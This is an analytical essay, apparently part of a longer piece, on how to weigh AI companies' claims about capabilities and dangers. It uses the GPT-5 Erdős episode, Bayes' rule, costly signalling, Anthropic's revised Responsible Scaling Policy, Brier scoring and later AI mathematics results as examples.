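The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website listing hundreds of problems left by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. In October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, posted that the company's GPT-5 had "solved" one of them by finding that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, his colleague Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science at the time, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

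Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). On his site, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode "embarrassing", Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

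Sellke accurately described the problems as "listed as open", but Weil's "previously unsolved" was false. Anyone who wrote down the exact claim would have had to ask what "open" meant, and the man who ran the website could have told them. The list's history also gave reason to doubt that "open" meant unsolved. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems on it went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, and that some of these had old solutions that had only just been rediscovered or verified.

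Bubeck seems more likely to have been careless than to have lied. The Decoder complains that he knew what GPT-5 had contributed and still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions". But he had explained the joke in his own earlier post, and it would have been foolish to tell a lie that Bloom could expose within hours.

Some of the reaction was careless too. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier", and wrote that the model had passed off answers from the internet as its own. But in the case Bubeck described, GPT-5 had correctly reported that the problem already had a solution, and people at OpenAI then oversold the results. The blunder was good evidence of how carefully OpenAI's staff checked their posts, but hardly any evidence of what the next model could do.

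### What an announcement is worth

Companies will probably announce real leaps in their models' abilities, but they may also announce leaps they haven't made. An observer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much an announcement should change the estimated probability that a leap is real. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 occasions on which a company might claim a leap, the leap is real on 300. Companies announce a leap with probability 0.9 when it is real and 0.6 when it isn't. An independent test then gives a favourable result with probability 0.8 if the leap is real and 0.1 if it isn't.

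| Evidence so far | Leap is real | No leap | Chance that the leap is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| The company announces a leap | 270 | 420 | 39% |
| An independent test is also favourable | 216 | 42 | 84% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its probability if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false:

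3/7 × (0.9/0.6) × (0.8/0.1) ≈ 5.1, or about 84%

The announcement multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the test multiplies them by 8. An unfavourable test result would have lowered the estimate from 39% to 12.5%.

All these numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to some of them. Someone who starts from 10% instead of 30% ends at 57% after the same announcement and the same test. The calculation also assumes that, among false leaps, those that companies announce are as likely to pass the test as those they don't, and that the same is true among real leaps.

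Most of the result depends on this assumption, which often fails. Suppose a faulty benchmark misled the company and the outside tester uses the same one. If a false leap now passes half the time instead of a tenth of the time, the final estimate drops from 84% to 51%. Or suppose the company invites five testers and publishes only the best result. A false leap then has a 41% chance of passing at least once, and the estimate drops to 61%. It therefore matters a great deal whether testers can publish without permission, or at least disclose that the company has removed something, as METR could at Anthropic.

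Researchers with no ties to a company can also be wrong. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype*, a briefing for policymakers from early 2025, cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study reporting that scientists with AI tools discovered 44% more materials. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the study's data. The briefing treated a single unreplicated paper as established fact, which is easy to do when the paper supports one's argument.

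### Costs that depend on the truth

When no test is available, the company's own conduct can serve as weaker evidence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied in *Decoding Intentions* (2023) how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable. It distinguishes four kinds of costly signal, originally developed for relations between states:

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
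|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it backs down | A public promise to test every model before release |
| Sunk costs | In advance, whatever happens later | Building expensive testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, and repeatedly | Letting outsiders keep track of the chips in a data centre |
| Reducible costs | In advance, but it can earn some of the money back | Research into models that people can understand, which may also sell better |

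*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) tested four kinds of signaling cost in experiments. All four made a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. The experiments concerned international relations, so they are only a rough guide to judging chief executives' claims.

A used-car dealer's guarantee is informative because it costs the dealer more if the car is bad. Similarly, a company's action is evidence for its claim only if the action would cost the company more if the claim were false. A testing laboratory costs the same whether or not the next model is dangerous, so building one is not evidence for any particular warning, though it shows that the company takes testing seriously or wants people to think so. Withholding a model is more informative, because the company loses sales either way but avoids lawsuits and perhaps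 a disaster only if the model really is dangerous.

CSET's main corporate example is of this kind. Anthropic held back its first chatbot, Claude, until OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because of the decision. The delay probably did hurt Anthropic, given how popular ChatGPT became, but nobody knows whether an earlier Claude would have been as popular. Amodei also told the story at a time when it made Anthropic look principled. The delay is fair evidence that Anthropic didn't want to start a race, but not that the first Claude was dangerous, which few people would now believe.

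A company that gives up revenue by withholding a model may gain something in return. If withholding Claude Mythos Preview caused even a small part of the rise in Anthropic's valuation that Marcus pointed out, the company may have gained more than it lost. An observer should therefore consider the net cost, which is much harder to estimate than the lost sales.

### The promise to pause

A public promise constrains a company only as long as the company can't easily drop it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and later described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe, unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

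Anthropic (2026) explained that its danger thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Nine months after releasing Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological weapons, and after supporting an extensive laboratory trial, it still had no strong evidence that the risk was high. This left it with a weak case for persuading governments and rivals to act. American politics had also moved towards competitiveness and growth, and some of the safeguards planned for later models were more than any single company could implement. The research organisation RAND considers the highest level of protection against theft by states "currently not possible".

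Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts most weight on competition. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. One executive told *TIME*, in remarks quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

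Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) argues that rigid promises can bind a company to things that turn out to be bad for safety. It adds that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and that Karnofsky knew of no plausible way to meet the security requirements by then without something like a pause, perhaps for years. Anthropic therefore gave up the promise shortly before it was likely to become hard to keep. Karnofsky says the main reason was that the old design had flaws, and he had been pushing for the change for about a year. That may also be true, but a promise that lasts only until it becomes hard to keep is a poor signal.

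Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out an escape clause in the old policy. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Yet a critic in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had, on more than a dozen occasions, described the policy as binding. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get that impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it. People who relied on conversations with staff thought they had a promise, even though a footnote made it conditional. This is a good reason to compare what a company tells different audiences.

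Anthropic had faced this objection before. In *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a spokesperson denied that the company could update the policy "at any time", saying that the board has to approve changes after consulting a trust. Anthropic still dropped the central promise. It had revised the policy three more times by 26 May, according to the version list on its website.

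There is little evidence that breaking the promise hurt Anthropic financially. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in the month it dropped the commitment and at $965 billion three months later. Because its revenue was growing so fast, the increase doesn't prove that investors were indifferent, but it does suggest that they would not have enforced the promise. Anthropic did lose some trust. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless.

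That goes too far, because a company can believe its own warnings and still refuse to pause alone. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely, and concluded that admitting this was better than keeping a promise Anthropic would not honour. They are right that admitting it is more honest, but outsiders had found the promise useful mainly as evidence, and now have less evidence of that kind.

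The change also affects how to read Anthropic's later statements. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige the company to stop, which gave it a reason to stay quiet. That made a declaration of danger quite credible and was grounds for some suspicion of an all-clear. With the pause gone, Anthropic has less reason to hide a crossing, but its announcement of one in November 2026, over AI speeding up its research, is weaker evidence of conviction than it would have been a year earlier.

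Version 3.0 retains some promises to delay. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one, or strong evidence that every relevant competitor can show that its own risks are contained. Anthropic itself decides whether either condition is met. A promise would bind the company much more tightly if somebody else could enforce it, for example through a law or a contract with a large penalty.

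A company's factual statements to investors and regulators deserve more weight than its publicity, because investors and regulators can sue over false statements. If the versions differ, the observer should use the one that would get the company into the most trouble if it were wrong.

### Is investors' money evidence?

People often argue that the claims must have some basis because serious investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into the companies. This is a fair point, because investors lose their own money if they are fooled, and huge sums are generally hard to raise for something that obviously won't work.

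An investment in an AI company can pay off even if AGI never comes. Suppose a company would be worth $5 trillion if it built AGI and is valued at $965 billion, as Anthropic was in May 2026. To pay that price, an investor who thinks the ordinary business is worth $300 billion would need to believe the chance of AGI is at least 14%, while one who thinks it is worth $900 billion would need to believe the chance is at least 1.6%. Since both would pay the same price, an observer cannot tell from it which investor is right or what either believes about AGI.

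Revenue is more informative, but it measures demand for current products rather than how close AGI is. The Centre for Future Generations argued in early 2025 that the AI boom differed from the internet bubble because the biggest AI companies already had substantial sales. Those sales have since grown enormously, but customers can pay for a good coding tool without having any view on when AGI will arrive.

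Treating investment as separate evidence can also count the same evidence twice. If investors bought shares because a chief executive told them AGI was near, their money adds no evidence beyond the chief executive's statement. It adds evidence only if they checked the claim in a way others couldn't, such as by having their own experts test an unreleased model. Investors rarely publish such checks, so funding should raise outsiders' confidence in the claim only slightly.

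### Keeping score

A speaker's record is useful only if somebody scores the misses and the successes by the same rule. The usual rule for forecasts with probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better.

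| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rule penalizes false confidence heavily and rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event has a 65% chance can expect a score of 0.23 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.29 by claiming 90% to sound impressive.

If "Minimal AGI" has not arrived by the end of 2027, Shane Legg's 65% forecast will receive a penalty of 0.42. Elon Musk gave no probability for his forecast about digital work. If the scorer treats it as a certainty and it fails, it will receive the maximum penalty of 1. A speaker who wants credit for sounding sure should also accept the penalty for being wrong, even if it may seem harsh. Words such as "probably" are harder to score. Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The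 penalty for that miss is 0.36 if "probably" means 60%, and 0.81 if it means 90%. The scorer has to choose the number before the deadline, when it is still unclear whom the choice will help.

Claims without a definition or a date, such as Greg Brockman's "AGI era", can't be scored, because nobody can mark them true or false. They should neither count as failures nor improve a speaker's reputation for foresight. If most of an executive's predictions are of this kind, an observer has no record to rely on, however often the executive seems to have been right.

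A single score is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Even when someone is right to give an event a 90% chance, it won't happen one time in ten. It takes dozens of forecasts to separate skill from luck, and comparisons are fair only if people answered the same questions, because some events are much easier to predict than others. No leader of an AI company has published that many checkable forecasts about AGI, which is another reason to keep any discount for their records modest.

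### Discounting for too long

In May 2026, seven months after its misleading Erdős claim, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose internal model had refuted one of Erdős's conjectures, this time with a new argument. Ignoring that announcement because of the earlier claim would have been a mistake.

The unit distance problem is to place dots on a sheet of paper so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Nine dots in a line give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. In 1946 Erdős proposed that, for large numbers of dots, no arrangement could do essentially better than a grid with carefully chosen spacing. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes how the model built a grid in a higher dimension, with special symmetries, and projected it onto the page like a shadow. The resulting arrangement has more pairs one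 unit apart than Erdős thought possible.

OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof before announcing it. One of them, Timothy Gowers of Cambridge, wrote that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close" to the standard of a leading journal. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem* notes that Bloom, who had exposed the earlier claim, also contributed comments.

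By then, a reader could rightly have trusted OpenAI's word less and still believed the result. If the reader starts again at 30% but, after the Erdős blunder, thinks OpenAI would announce a false leap with probability 0.8 instead of 0.6, the announcement raises the estimate only to about 33%. But if experts accept a correct proof with probability 0.95 and a wrong one with probability 0.01, their approval then raises it to 98%. Distrust of OpenAI should reduce the weight of what the company says, but it has no bearing on a proof that other people have checked.

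The mathematicians confirmed that Erdős's conjecture was false, but they had seen only an edited version of the model's reasoning, so readers had to rely more on OpenAI for the claim that the model found the argument without help. The mathematicians also noted that the tools were not new. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto thought the model had been lucky to find a problem where experts had missed a fairly simple approach. He guessed correctly that such problems might not be very rare.

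In August OpenAI reported results on ten more open problems from an internal version of Astra. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at its existing model's prices. OpenAI did not provide a full list of the problems the model failed to solve. A commenter at Understanding AI guesses that it solved at most 1 to 5% of the conjectures OpenAI tried, which would imply at least 200 to 1,000 attempts for ten successes.

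That missing number is essential for judging a claim that AI can solve most problems a mathematician gives it. In the same comment, Understanding AI notes that AI had solved only three of 50 problems in a collection assembled for this purpose. But one success is enough to show that AI can make important original contributions at all. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes that collection, calls the unit distance result an "existence proof" in this sense. In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR judged in August 2026 that discovery in mathematics was probably speeding up, but that the value of AI's contributions was difficult to quantify. Researchers were submitting twice as many papers in some areas as a year before, though this may not mean they were making more discoveries.

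By then OpenAI had also tried and failed to solve the Millennium problems, seven famous questions with a prize of $1 million each. In September it published a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. On Friday 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that the proof took 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. On Saturday independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had accepted it.

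On the Friday, Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, had sensibly called it "huge news, if true" and explained that experts still had to confirm that the theorem written in Lean was the right one. He lost nothing by waiting a day for the check, and scepticism of this kind ends when the check is done. A more harmful kind has no end, because the sceptic treats each success as the new minimum. Such a sceptic can say that AI only searches the literature, then that it only combines known tools, then that it only solves problems that happen to suit it. Each remark may be fair at the time, but together they can keep a person from ever changing their mind.

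Writing down a standard in advance prevents this. In October 2025 a sceptic could have written: "I will accept that AI does original mathematics when outside experts confirm a result that a leading journal would publish." That sceptic would have changed their mind in May 2026, six months before the Riemann hypothesis. A believer can likewise name a result that should appear by a certain date, and lower their estimate if it doesn't.

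### The checklist applied to two claims

The table applies the procedure to an imminence claim that Musk made in August 2026 and to the danger claim that Anthropic and OpenAI made together on 5 December. The estimates in the last row are judgements, and later evidence should change them.

| Step | Musk: AI will do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI: unreleased models helped find weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet |
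|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim, deadline, test | The deadline is clear but the test is missing. A fair one: by 31 December 2027 an AI system beats specialists at every task in a varied set of computer work that neither xAI nor its critics chose. | The companies name no system and give no date for publishing details. A fair test: independent cryptographers reproduce an attack on something in wide use. |
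| 2. Who can check? | Anyone with access to the best public models, once the deadline has passed. | The two companies and the US government. Other cryptographers can't until they see the method or set a challenge. |
| 3. What would be costly if it were false? | Very little. Musk did not accept Marcus's offer of a bet. | Both companies are replacing their own cryptography years earlier than planned. That is a real cost, though a small one for them. |
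| 4. Other audiences | See whether SpaceX, which owns xAI, gives investors the same date in its securities filings. | The National Security Agency advised an immediate move to new cryptography on 2 December, which fits the claim. |
| 5. Record | His forecast for the end of 2025 failed. | Outside tests largely supported both companies' main warnings about hacking in 2026, but Anthropic's model overrated the severity of many flaws. |
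| 6. What would change your mind? | Up: by mid-2027 AI beats specialists at nearly all of the tasks. Down: by then it still fails at many that an ordinary office worker can do. | Up: a standards body withdraws a scheme in wide use because of the findings. Down: outside experts see the method and find only a trivial speed-up. |
| Estimate in early December 2026 | About 15%. This scores 0.02 if Musk is wrong and 0.72 if he is right. | About 90% that the weaknesses are real. How serious they are remains unknown. |
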